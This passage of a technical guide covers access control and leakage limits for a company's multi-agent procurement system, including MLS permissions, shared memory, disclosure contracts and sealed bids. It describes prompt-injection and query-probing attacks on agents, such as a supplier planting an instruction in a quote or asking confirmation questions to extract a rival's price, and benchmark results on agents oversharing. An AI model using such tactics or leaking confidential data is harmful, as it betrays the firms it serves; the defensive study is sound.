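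A hostile member can split the group by sending a commit that works for some members and fails for others. In the tree of eight, A could send E, F and G a wrong secret and lock them out. If E, F and G were offline at the time, B, C and D would carry on without noticing. As a precaution, before accepting a commit, the group could wait for one acknowledgement from each branch that receives a new secret. A full tree of eight would need three acknowledgements.

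Removal stops an agent from reading later messages, but the agent keeps what it has already read. Chat applications often store messages unencrypted, and agents tend to keep even more copies, in their context, saved notes, summaries and logs. If a price is still in L's notes, an attacker who breaks into L can read it without the deleted key. The buyer can clear its own agents' notes, but it can't check what S1 has kept. If S1 saw the buyer's maximum price before being removed, the buyer should expect S1 to use that number in its next bid.

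## Setting permissions inside a group channel

By default, every member of an MLS group can read, post, add agents and remove other members. This suits a group of friends better than a buyer, a supplier and a delivery firm. T has to read pickup orders, but it has no reason to invite anyone. The buyer should therefore decide on seven rights separately:

- reading new messages
- posting
- addressing a particular agent
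- inviting
- removing
- seeing messages from before the agent joined
- changing the rules

*Room Policy for the More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) Protocol* (Mahy, 2026) gives most of these rights names that software can check. It is an internet draft for making different companies' chat apps work together over MLS. Each participant has one role, and each role has a list of capabilities. Sending and receiving are separate capabilities, so a role can allow reading without posting. A role also lists the role changes its holder may make. For example, a moderator might be able to add an ordinary participant but not an administrator. Without this limit, an agent that can invite others could bring in an accomplice with more rights than its own.

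The draft only reserves a name for the right to address a particular agent, though a separate setting lets bots message individual members. Another setting lets a bot send each member different content, which a poker bot needs to deal cards. In a delivery group, that setting would let B give S1 and T different pickup times, so the buyer should leave it off. The draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless someone renews it, and its security section is still a placeholder.

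### Three channels for the purchasing company

The buyer might give the moderator's role to the membership program, which works from the approved list, and use the same three approvers as for payments.

| Right | Internal channel (B, F, L) | Notices (one inbox per supplier) | Delivery group for order 118 (B, S1, T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | All three | Each supplier, in its own inbox | All three |
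| Post | All three | B only | All three |
| Address a particular agent | B may address F or L, and they may address only B | B, by choosing an inbox | Any member may address any other |
| Invite | Membership program | Membership program | Membership program |
| Remove | Membership program or any one approver | Membership program or any one approver | Membership program or any one approver |
| See earlier messages | No newcomer | A supplier's replacement agent, for notices still in force | No newcomer |
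| Change the rules | Two of three approvers | Two of three approvers | Two of three approvers |

Removing an agent takes less approval than changing the rules because a mistaken removal usually causes only a delay. A mistaken invitation can reveal a price, which cannot be undone.

The internal channel conflicts with the buyer's access matrix, which doesn't let L write to F. F receives everything L posts in the channel, including any instruction L has copied from a supplier's contract. The addressing rule reduces the risk of prompt injection if F's software gives its model only the messages addressed to F. It doesn't keep L's other messages secret from F, because F still has the keys to them.

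The reader-set rule still applies, so B must keep S1's price out of the delivery group.

Suppose the buyer put S1 and S2 in one notice channel where only B could post. The suppliers couldn't write to each other there, but MLS gives every member the full member list, so S2 would learn that S1 is its only competitor. If the buyer later dropped S1, S2 would see S1 leave the list and could raise its price. S2 would also know whom to contact if it wanted to fix prices. Pseudonyms would hide S1's name but not the number of bidders. Mahy notes that read receipts can also reveal when participants are online. With separate inboxes, B has to send each notice twice, but neither supplier learns about the other.

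### Publishing and subscribing

The notice inboxes are a small publish-and-subscribe system. B publishes a message to a named topic, and the broker forwards it to every agent subscribed to that topic. The broker needs separate rules for publishing and subscribing. B may publish to `notices/S1` and `notices/S2`, and each supplier may subscribe only to its own topic.

Wildcard subscriptions can bypass per-topic permissions. In the messaging protocol MQTT, a subscription to `notices/#` covers every topic under `notices`. If the broker checks only that S1 may subscribe to some topic under `notices`, S1 receives S2's notices too. The broker should check that S1 may read every topic the pattern covers, or check S1's rights again before delivering each message.

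A right to subscribe can also give access to a message sent earlier. If the publisher requests it, an MQTT broker can keep the last message on a topic and send it to each new subscriber. The buyer should use this only for notices that a newcomer may see, such as the current bidding deadline.

A dishonest broker can ignore its own rules, so S1 still needs to check B's signature on each notice.

### Who enforces the rights

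According to Mahy, the broker can enforce only two of the draft's message rights. It can refuse to forward a member's posts and stop delivering messages to a member. The members' software has to enforce the others, such as the right to delete someone else's message. A ban on copying text depends on the reader's software, so it is useless against a dishonest reader.

Separate keys are the third way to enforce rights. The buyer can encrypt some messages with keys that only part of the group has.

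| Enforcement | What it can stop | Who defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | S1 posting in the notice inboxes, or receiving S2's notices | A dishonest broker |
| Recipients' software | L adding S1 to the internal channel, or T changing the delivery group's rules | A compromised member that reads or copies messages it already has the keys for |
| Separate keys | T reading a message for B, F and L, even with the broker's help | A compromised member that has the key and passes on the content |

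The buyer can use keys to limit who can read messages and recipients' software to limit who can post or change the membership. The broker's checks are still useful because they stop unwanted messages before agents spend time on them.

### Rules that recipients enforce

MlsGov, the prototype by Namavari and colleagues, keeps every member's copy of the rules the same by adding a type of MLS proposal that carries rule changes. A member commits this proposal the same way it commits a proposal to add a member.

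When a member requests an action, each recipient's software works through these steps:

1. It checks the sender's signature.
2. It looks up the sender's role and carries out the action if the role allows it.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the first policy that covers this type of action. That policy can accept the request, reject it or wait for votes.

If T tries to add a subcontractor to the delivery group and neither its role nor any policy allows this, B's and S1's software rejects the request. A broker helping T can still split the group by withholding some messages, but members will detect the split as soon as a message crosses from one part to the other.

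A newcomer is easier to deceive because it gets its first copy of the rules from whoever invited it. MlsGov has the newcomer send the group a hash of the rules it received. If the inviter supplied false rules, the hash doesn't match, and the honest members reject the newcomer's messages.

Namavari and colleagues measured the costs with members in the eastern United States and servers in the west:

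| Operation | Group size | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a short text | 64 | 0.26 seconds | 3.5 KB |
| Rename the group | 64 | 0.36 seconds | 45 KB |
| Add 63 members | 64 | 0.49 seconds | 177 KB |
| Have everyone vote | 1,024 | 0.50 seconds | 9.5 KB per voter |
| Collect and commit the votes | 1,024 | 1.58 seconds | 4.2 MB for the member that does it |

The network accounted for more than 99% of the time needed to send a text. MlsGov's extra signature added about 880 bytes to a message. The remaining processing time and the extra bytes would hardly matter to six purchasing agents.

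The prototype's voting policy would be a bigger problem. It waits for every current member to vote before applying a simple majority, so one offline approver would block every decision. The buyer would need a policy that approves a decision as soon as two approvers agree. MlsGov also doesn't hide the member list from the broker or stop members from reading messages.

### Keys that limit what a member reads

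*Bots can Snoop* measured how much more a bot can read than it needs. One Discord bot answered commands with links to programming tutorials. It could read all 246,685 messages in its group, but only 580 of them (0.24%) were commands for it. The data is from 2019 and 2020 and covers one simple bot, so the percentage isn't a good estimate for agents that need more context.

In a second dataset of public Telegram groups, about 42,500 of 1.17 million users (3.6%) had encountered the same bot in more than one group. The bot's developer could link what those users did in different groups. A delivery agent that belongs to both suppliers' groups could similarly link activity across them, which is another reason for the delivery firm to use a separate agent for each supplier.

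Telegram, Slack and Discord can limit which messages a bot receives, but they do this without end-to-end encryption, so the platforms can read the messages. LINE turns off end-to-end encryption when a bot joins a group. Keybase keeps the encryption and gives each bot its own key, but a bot can't replace that key if someone steals it.

The researchers' protocol, SnoopGuard, also gives each bot a separate key, and lets the bot update it. Suppose B, F and L want T to read delivery orders in their channel and nothing else:

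1. B, F and L each store a trigger function for T, which is a test that returns 1 if T should receive a message and 0 if it shouldn't.
2. B writes "Collect order 118 on Tuesday". B's own software runs the test before sending, and it returns 1.
3. B updates the group's secret and derives a message key from it. F and L can derive the same key.
4. B encrypts the message with this key, then encrypts the key separately for T.
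5. B's next message is about S1's price, and the test returns 0. B encrypts it with a key that T never gets, so T can't read it even if the broker forwards it.

SnoopGuard also hides which member sent a message to the bot. That protects people in a chat, but T needs to know that the order came from B and not from L. The buyer would have to put B's signed envelope inside the encrypted message, which would remove the sender's anonymity.

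On a Mac mini, sending a message to 50 users and 10 bots took about 10 milliseconds over MLS. Adding a bot to a group of 50 took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 30 for ordinary MLS. Sending takes more work as the number of bots grows, because each bot that should read the message needs its own encrypted copy of the key.

The protection depends on the trigger function, which the bot's developer normally supplies. A dishonest developer could write one that returns 1 for every message. The buyer should therefore write its own function, and it should check for a message type such as "delivery order", because a search for words like "pickup" could also release a message about prices.

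The researchers assume that bots only read what they receive and don't conspire with members or the platform. Separate keys can't keep the price from T if F sends it to T. The platform can also see which messages trigger a bot, unless the sender adds random data that looks like an encrypted key whenever the bot isn't meant to read the message.

If only one agent has restricted read access, the buyer could more easily have B send T's orders in a separate conversation. SnoopGuard is more useful when many agents need different parts of the same discussion.

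### Shared memory and later readers

Shared memory is a store where agents save notes for others to find later. It works like a channel whose readers may not exist yet when an agent posts. If B saves S2's price, an agent the buyer deploys later could find it. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark, treats shared memory as a leakage channel alongside messages between agents.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a separate store. Searching shared memory by relevance doesn't control access to it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a score based on a note's text can't indicate who may read the note or whether someone has since marked its source private.

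Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, check permissions when an agent searches the store. They use two graphs that can change at any time. One records which users may call which agents, and the other records which agents may use which resources, such as databases. Each note m keeps a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). An agent a that is working for user u at time t may retrieve

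M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at time t. The user must have access to every agent that contributed to the note, and the agent must have access to every source used in it. Private notes are available only to the user who created them.

Suppose B uses two databases, one for each supplier's quotes, to write a shared note comparing prices. The buyer's lawyer may call both B and L. Whether L can retrieve the note for the lawyer depends on L's current access:

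| Day | Quote databases L may use | Can L retrieve the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | S1's | No |
| Tuesday | S1's and S2's | Yes |
| Friday | S1's | No |

The note itself never changes. On Friday, L can't retrieve it again, though it may have kept a copy.

This resembles the reader-set rule, because a note based on two sources requires permission for both. But the permissions are only as precise as the list of resources. If the buyer kept all quotes in one database, an agent with access to S1's price could also see S2's. New permissions apply to old notes, so an agent that joins in March can retrieve Monday's note if it has the right access. The buyer could use each note's creation time to hide notes from before the agent joined.

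Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three tests with simulated users. In the first, five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90, and shared memory reduced calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61%, with the largest reduction when half of the questions overlapped. Accuracy was only slightly lower without sharing, so the main benefit was fewer calls. In the second test, four business roles had different levels of access, and sharing still reduced calls. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy in this test because they had no correct answers for comparison.

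In the third test, the researchers granted and then revoked permissions among five users and five agents. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. This shows the system follows changing permissions in normal use, but the test included no attacker trying to get around them. The framework also uses a language model to redact and rewrite notes before storing them, and the researchers acknowledge that such models can breach policy.

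A correct rule also has to cover every way of reading the store. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a memory service in live use. The service kept customers' records separate, but when an agent requested a record by its ID, the service didn't check the narrower access limits within a single customer. At the buyer's firm, this fault would have let L read a note reserved for F if L had the note's ID. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

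The buyer also shouldn't rely on a model to decide what each reader may see. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants on shared records from hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions across 91 long scenarios. The assistants had the asker's identity and the relevant policy, but no method gave useful answers while reliably enforcing both access rules and deletions. Systems that searched an external memory still leaked unauthorized or deleted information. *AIM* (2026) instead applies access rules in the search index, so other users' private notes never reach the model.

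### Rights tied to one conversation

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that ties access to conversation threads. When a user starts a thread, the platform starts a separate instance of the agent for that user and task. Only the thread's participants can access it. Each agent also has owner, maintainer and participant roles, which determine who may configure or talk to it.

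Every instance gets its own certificate and can reach only the services that a policy explicitly allows. The platform stores passwords and keys for tools in separate containers, away from the process that runs the model. By default, it stops an instance after five minutes without activity and deletes the instance's network identity.

The buyer could negotiate with S1 in one thread and S2 in another. If S1 planted an instruction to reveal S2's price, the instance reading it wouldn't have that price in its context. A third instance could compare the bids in a thread with no suppliers.

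When an instance stops, however, the platform keeps the thread's history and files and attaches them to a new instance when the next message arrives. A malicious instruction from Monday could therefore still be in the thread on Tuesday, even though the agent has a new certificate. Agents can also open threads with other agents, so the instance comparing bids might pass S2's price to the one negotiating with S1 unless another rule prevents it.

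Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but don't test it against attacks. They also say Agyn's relationship-based permissions need wider coverage. They don't specify whether someone who joins a thread later can see earlier messages, so the buyer should check this before inviting a supplier.

### How channels leak despite these rights

Inherited membership can admit agents that nobody meant to invite. Suppose the buyer lets every agent with the delivery role join every delivery group. When the delivery firm adds an agent to work for S2, that agent can also read S1's pickup schedule. Mahy's draft allows a safer form of inheritance for rooms that belong to a parent room. Everyone in the smaller room must also belong to the parent, but joining the parent doesn't give access to the smaller room. Anyone who leaves the parent loses access to both.

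The draft also lets a room admit anyone whose credential contains certain claims, such as membership in a particular department. Whoever can edit those claims can change who gets in. A banned member can't use this rule to return, because they stay on the participant list and the rule applies only to those who aren't on it.

New members of an MLS group can't decrypt earlier messages, but a current member can send them a copy. Mahy's draft lets a room forbid this or restrict it to certain roles and a certain period, and warns that sharing history substantially weakens forward secrecy. Software can apply these settings to a history-sharing feature, but it may not detect B summarizing earlier messages for a new agent that asks what it missed.

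*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a safer way to bring newcomers up to date. Its shared workspaces contain task settings and finished work, but never conversation transcripts. The buyer could likewise give a replacement delivery agent the order number, address and pickup time without sharing the discussion that led to them.

An agent that belongs to two channels can also relay information between them. Suppose T asks in the delivery group why the pickup has moved, and B answers that L is still disputing S1's warranty terms. B is allowed to read the internal channel and post in the delivery group, so the channel permissions don't block the message, but S1 now knows the buyer's legal position. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) distinguishes recipients who were originally authorized to have information from agents that receive it only because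 of how the system connects them. It also notes that agents often retell a task in their own words, so a filter that looks for exact phrases could miss the leak.

The buyer can reduce this risk by letting only B's fresh delivery instance join the delivery group. An ordinary program can send that instance the new pickup time when the schedule changes. The instance won't be able to explain the delay, but T can still collect the parts.

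## Limiting what a permitted message reveals

B has to read both suppliers' prices to compare the bids, and it has to write to T to arrange a delivery. With those two permissions, it can tell T that S1 won order 118 at $38,000 after S2 asked for $40,000, although T needs neither price. Channel rights don't prevent this, because B is allowed to post in the channel. A reader set blocks it only if B's software detects the price in the message. Some recipients may also read far more than they need; for example, F can pay an invoice without L's opinion of the warranty.

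### What agents tell each other

The *AgentLeak* benchmark measures how often agents overshare. Its 1,000 tasks come from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the median task, the agents hold 29 private fields and need three of them. An agent that books a follow-up appointment, for example, has the patient's whole record but needs only the name and preferred times. A coordinating agent passes part of the work to a second agent. The researchers ran the tasks on five models and counted a leak whenever at least one unneeded field appeared:

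| Model | Runs with a leak in the final output | Runs with a leak in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked something internally but the final output was clean. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak.

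These are rates of oversharing, and most of the extra fields reached only a cooperating agent. The oversharing still matters because anyone who compromises that agent or reads its logs gets the fields too. In the paper's main results, agents leaked through messages in 69.3% of the attack-free runs and 66.3% of the runs with the strongest attacks. This contradicts the paper's claim that attacks explain much of the 68.8%, which it bases on a smaller sample of attack-free runs where agents leaked only 28% to 35% of the time.

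All five models date from 2024, but a more recent demonstration in *AgentCIScope* (2026) shows that the problem hasn't disappeared. Someone in human resources asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background-check record that the manager doesn't need. This single case doesn't show how often this happens.

A model can leak little in these tests because it shares little of anything. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between two agents using seven open models. The models that shared more of the facts needed for the task also shared more inappropriate ones. Qwen3 4B passed on about 46% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B passed on 25% and 0.8%. Leakage rose as much as threefold when conversations went from one turn to six.

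*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* reports that agents revealed the protected value 26% of the time when a turn asked them to confirm something, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn. Supplier S1 could exploit this by writing "just to confirm, the other offer is $40,000?", so B should have a fixed reply ready.

The same researchers varied how they connected the agents. The share of tasks with a leak stayed between 61% and 63%, but the wiring changed who received the information. In a seven-agent hierarchy, it reached an agent outside the original pair in about half of the tasks. They then compared two filters. Blanket redaction removed every sensitive value it found, and the other filter first checked whether the recipient was allowed to have it:

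| | No filter | Blanket redaction | Filter that checks the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures that remained | 96.7% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| Permitted disclosures that survived | Not applicable | 20.5% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient is better, since it stops nearly as many disclosures and breaks much less. But the detector missed the secret in 95.5% of the disclosures that remained. It's easier to build the message from permitted fields in the first place.

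### One delivery message, step by step

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, take this approach with a protocol called Minimum-Necessary Communication. Each message carries a disclosure contract:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

The six parts might look like this when B arranges the delivery of order 118:

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Purpose | Arrange the delivery |
| r | Recipient | T |
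| F | Allowed fields | Delivery date, parcel size |
| ℓ | Lifetime | Until the end of 15 December |
| φ | Permitted onward uses, such as forwarding and logging | None |
| μ | Whether an agent may save it to memory | No |

The application, not B's model, issues the contract and generates a short list of possible messages. A validator rejects those that break the contract or don't give T enough to do its job. MNC then sends whichever remaining message has the lowest estimated risk:

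| Possible message | Result |
|---|---|
| S1 won at $38,000, S2 bid $40,000, deliver one pallet on 15 December | Rejected, because it contains the price and a rival bid |
| Deliver one pallet on 15 December, insured for $38,000 | Rejected, because the insured value gives away the price |
| Deliver on 15 December | Rejected, because T can't choose a vehicle |
| Deliver on 15 December, with the exact dimensions and weight | Acceptable, but T could estimate how many parts the buyer ordered |
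| Deliver one pallet on 15 December | Sent |

A reference monitor, a program that every message must pass through, checks the message's recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry time before releasing it. It checks again if an agent tries to forward the message, log it, save it or read it back from memory. If an agent summarizes the message, the summary inherits the contract, and the agent may tighten its terms but not loosen them.

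The later checks work only where a monitor can observe what happens. The buyer can monitor B, F and L, but once the message reaches T, the buyer has only the delivery firm's promise not to forward it. The buyer should therefore put most of its effort into choosing which fields to send.

MNC also picks only from the list of messages that the application's developers supplied, so it won't necessarily find the least revealing message possible. If the developers forget to include the "one pallet" version, T gets the exact dimensions.

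### How well it worked, and what it cost

Xu and colleagues ran 200 coordination tasks on each of three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five automated attackers tried to guess a secret, first from the public result alone and then with the internal messages as well. The last column shows how much the messages improved the most successful attacker's accuracy:

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
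|---|---|---|
| Agents share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 24.6 points |
| Rewriting messages to remove private content | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Short receipts only | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a limit on total disclosure | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| The same, with a trusted broker for difficult cases | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

Surprisingly, the agents completed more tasks when they shared less. The short receipts did almost as well as MNC, so small models may simply handle brief, structured messages better. Larger models might not show the same gain.

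A separate set of tests covered procurement, medical referrals and staffing, and included more familiar defenses. Unprotected messages improved the attackers' accuracy by 33 to 67 points, depending on the model doing the guessing. Redaction and fact-level access control reduced this gain but didn't eliminate it, while MNC's receipts didn't improve the attackers' accuracy at all. Xu and colleagues report that agents given privacy prompts also revealed private information in their messages.

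Each of these defenses is incomplete. A privacy prompt works only if the model follows it. Redaction can delete the word "medical" from a schedule and still leave a pattern of weekly absences that suggests treatment. Fact-level access control doesn't cover what B writes after reading the price.

MNC reduces task completion when the recipient needs evidence derived from the secret. In 400 such cases, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With MNC, they completed 68.4% and exposed it in 4.2%. Handing the hardest cases to a trusted broker raised completion to 80.4%, but the agents used the broker in 41.6% of cases, and somebody has to run it and trust it with the secrets.

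Another test kept the message text fixed and varied only the enforcement. Rewriting alone enforces nothing, so it let through 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as saving or forwarding the message. MNC let through 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of the permitted messages. Inside the buyer's own systems, this result is the best reason to attach a contract to a message rather than only shorten it.

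### Firewalls between free text and the agent

MNC controls what B sends. But S1 may also try to talk B into revealing more, and for this Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put two filters around the agent. The first converts incoming messages into a restricted format:

1. A language model turns S1's quote into fields such as part number, unit price, quantity and delivery date.
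2. An ordinary program compares each field with a fixed list of names, types and values, and deletes anything that isn't on it.
3. The program replaces names and other free text with labels such as "supplier_1".

If the quote ends with an instruction for B to reveal the lowest competing offer, the instruction never reaches B's model because there is no field for it. The instruction might change the output of the model in step 1, but the program in step 2 still accepts only valid fields.

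The second filter reduces the detail in private data before the agent receives it. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area". This filter never receives messages from outside, so a supplier can't influence it.

The tests used 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. With both filters, attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 succeeded 10.2% of the time, down from 84.7%, and attempts to manipulate its actions succeeded 3.4% of the time, down from 60.4%. In the travel tasks, 21% to 29% of the privacy attacks still succeeded with either filter alone, compared with 7.8% with both. GPT-5 covered about as much of each travel task as before, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about four points.

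Abdelnabi and colleagues found that sharing data in less detail protected privacy much better than either passing each piece in full or blocking it. On the same subset of travel attacks, 5.5% of privacy attacks got past their filter, compared with 67.3% for the all-or-nothing filter. Most of the leaks that remained in their system gave a more precise value than necessary, such as an exact amount in euros where a range would have been enough.

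Quotes suit this format well because they consist mainly of numbers and dates, but in a negotiation over warranty wording, L would lose much of what it needs to read. Several vague fields can together reveal a precise fact. If B tells S1 only that its rival is nearby, works in titanium and can deliver in three days, S1 probably knows which firm that is. The format also can't detect lies, because a false delivery date passes every check if it is a valid date.

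### Tracking information through the agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks data with labels. FIDES applies the reader-set rule before an agent sends anything, and it also labels data by whether it came from a trusted source. Labels can apply to single fields, so the buyer could let T read an order's delivery date but not its price.

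FIDES stores restricted data in variables so that one secret does not restrict everything the model writes. B's main model would see only a name such as `quote_S2`, which it could pass to F without reading the contents. If B needs to know something about the quote, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label records that form, and the policy may allow a controlled kind of declassification, releasing a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

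The policy can also depend on who might have influenced a release. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, describes a rule that lets data go to an unauthorized reader only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to release it. The buyer could announce a winner under this rule, provided a trusted program makes the announcement and no supplier's text affects it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Using GPT-4o with these policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. The guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if B asks T for extra insurance only on orders above $30,000, T learns something about the price from the request. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would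 block too much ordinary work.

The three systems complement each other:

| | What it limits | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNC | The content and later use of each message | A good list of possible messages | Later use by outside firms |
| Firewalls | Free text coming in and detail going out | A subject with predictable fields | False values, and fields that reveal more together |
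| FIDES | Data reaching the wrong readers | Correct labels | Inference from the agent's choices |

The buyer could use a fixed format for suppliers' quotes, labels inside its own systems, and a short contract for each outgoing message. Cooperating agents may still hide information in permitted messages, so rules about content cannot guarantee secrecy.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer seems harmless because it reveals so little, but S1 can ask more than once. Suppose S2's price per part is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and B will say whether the price is above any figure S1 names. If the price is $700, S1 needs ten questions:

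| Is S2's price above... | Answer | Range that remains | Possible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $512 | Yes | $513–1,024 | 512 |
| $768 | No | $513–768 | 256 |
| $640 | Yes | $641–768 | 128 |
| $704 | No | $641–704 | 64 |
| $672 | Yes | $673–704 | 32 |
| $688 | Yes | $689–704 | 16 |
| $696 | Yes | $697–704 | 8 |
| $700 | No | $697–700 | 4 |
| $698 | Yes | $699–700 | 2 |
| $699 | Yes | $700 | 1 |

S1 can ask less openly by offering $512, then $768, and seeing whether B calls each offer competitive. B would give that answer in any normal negotiation.

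The general limit is simple. If each answer has k possible values, n answers reveal at most

n × log₂ k bits

With k = 2 and n = 10, the limit is 10 bits, exactly enough to identify one of 1,024 prices. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of a questioning game between models, proves this limit for a questioner that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The limit holds even if some answers are wrong.

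Refusals count as answers too. If B refused only when an offer was within $20 of S2's price, S1 would learn from a refusal that its offer was close. When B can reply "yes", "no" or "I can't tell you", and the refusal depends on the price, seven replies could be enough to reveal it, because they can form 3⁷ = 2,187 different sequences. B should therefore stop after a fixed number of answers, whatever the price is.

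*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls the wider problem compositional leakage, in which each response follows the policy but several together disclose a secret. One remedy is to limit the total disclosed. *PlanTwin* (2026), a system that limits what a cloud model learns about local data, gives each field a weight, adds up the weights of the fields disclosed about an object, and blocks any release that would exceed the object's limit. The weights are heuristics and don't measure information exactly. For S2's price, the buyer could count the bits it reveals. If S1 halved the range with each yes-or-no question, three answers would leave it with 128 possible prices.

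The total has to be counted per secret rather than per conversation. Otherwise S1's firm could get more answers by using more agents, as it could with SAGA's keys.

Changing the random noise with each message can reveal more than reusing it. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tested this with 60 simulated firms that each asked a model 16 questions about the same product, with the real numbers disguised. When every question used a new disguise, an attacker recovered more margins and costs as the questions accumulated. With one disguise for all 16, the attacker did little better than with a single question. Similarly, if B tells S1 that the best offer is between $650 and $750 and later says it is between $690 and $800, S1 can conclude that it is between $690 and $750. B should choose one range and repeat it.

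Evidence is mixed on how much an agent can infer without asking pointed questions. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* looked for secrets that could be reconstructed from messages that didn't state them, and confirmed none in about 179,000 checks. *InferPriv* (2026) found that recipients learned substantially more about users' sensitive attributes from indirect clues than from direct disclosure, and that privacy prompts didn't eliminate this. The first study used ordinary exchanges between agents and looked for a specific value, which may be harder to recover than a personal attribute. Neither result should reassure the buyer much, because S1 chooses its questions and has a reason to choose revealing ones.

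The buyer's own price limit can leak in the same way. If B raises its offer quickly at first and then in smaller and smaller steps, S1 can estimate the most it will pay. Encryption doesn't help, because S1 is supposed to receive the offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to the offers, with a mathematical limit on what the whole sequence reveals. That limit matters because independent noise on each offer would have the weakness described above. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the method reduced the accuracy of these estimates by 43% to 50%, and 90.4% of the negotiations still ended in a deal.

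### Sealed bids

B can't leak a price that it doesn't have yet. A cryptographic commitment lets S2 fix its bid before the deadline and reveal it afterwards:

1. S2 chooses its price and a long random nonce.
2. It computes C = H(order, bidder, price, nonce), where H is a hash function, and sends only C to B.
3. S1 does the same.
4. After the deadline, each supplier sends B its price and nonce.
5. B recomputes both hashes. If S2 has changed its price, the hash no longer matches C.

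Without the nonce, S1 could hash all 1,024 possible prices and see which hash matched S2's commitment. Including the bidder's name in the commitment prevents S1 from submitting a copy of S2's commitment as its own.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives a message format for sealed bids between agents in which the bid contains both the hash and the price, and only the auctioneer may see it before the close. This format prevents a supplier from changing its bid later, but it doesn't protect S2 if a planted instruction causes the auctioneer's agent to pass the price on. The buyer should therefore leave the price out until the deadline.

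Once bidding closes, B could still tell S1 what S2 bid. S1 can't lower its own bid at that point, but it can refuse to open it, so the buyer needs a rule for bidders who do this, such as making them forfeit a deposit. S1 can also use the information in the next auction.

A sealed bid also prevents negotiation, so the suppliers can't propose a cheaper material or ask what the buyer would accept in exchange for faster delivery. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to apply commitments to agents that communicate in free-form language. S2 could commit to a whole written proposal, but the hash wouldn't show whether its earlier messages had hinted at the price.

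### Comparing bids that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, so the losing price can stay secret even from the buyer. In one common method, S2 splits its price into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. No single share reveals the price, but the servers can use the shares together to work out and announce who made the lowest bid. If enough of the servers conspire, they can reconstruct the price.

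Secure computation can also handle negotiations over several issues at once, such as price, quantity and delivery date. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, tested a version that reveals only the final agreement. With 17 agents, it took nearly three hours (about 10,659 seconds) on a laptop. That might be acceptable for an annual contract but would be too slow for arranging a same-day delivery.

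The agents have to express their preferences as numbers and agree on a formula beforehand. The computation doesn't protect what B and S1 say to each other in ordinary text before it starts. The result also reveals information, because if S1 wins, it knows that S2 asked for more. If the buyer lets S1 change its bid and run the comparison again, S1 can find S2's price in about ten rounds, just as it could with yes-or-no questions.

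## Revoking access, keeping records and testing the controls

Suppose an attacker takes over T while it is arranging the delivery for order 118. T still holds valid credentials, so it passes every identity check. The buyer has to notice the takeover, revoke T's access everywhere, and find out afterwards what T did.

### Fourteen minutes of access

T sends 30 requests a minute. The booking service accepts any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired:

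| Time | Event | Requests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The attacker takes over T | 0 |
| 10:04 | The buyer notices and cancels T's token at its authorization server | 120 |
| 10:14 | The token expires | 420 |

The cancellation had no effect because the booking service never checks tokens with the authorization server. T therefore had 4 + 10 = 14 minutes, time for 14 × 30 = 420 requests at 30 per minute.

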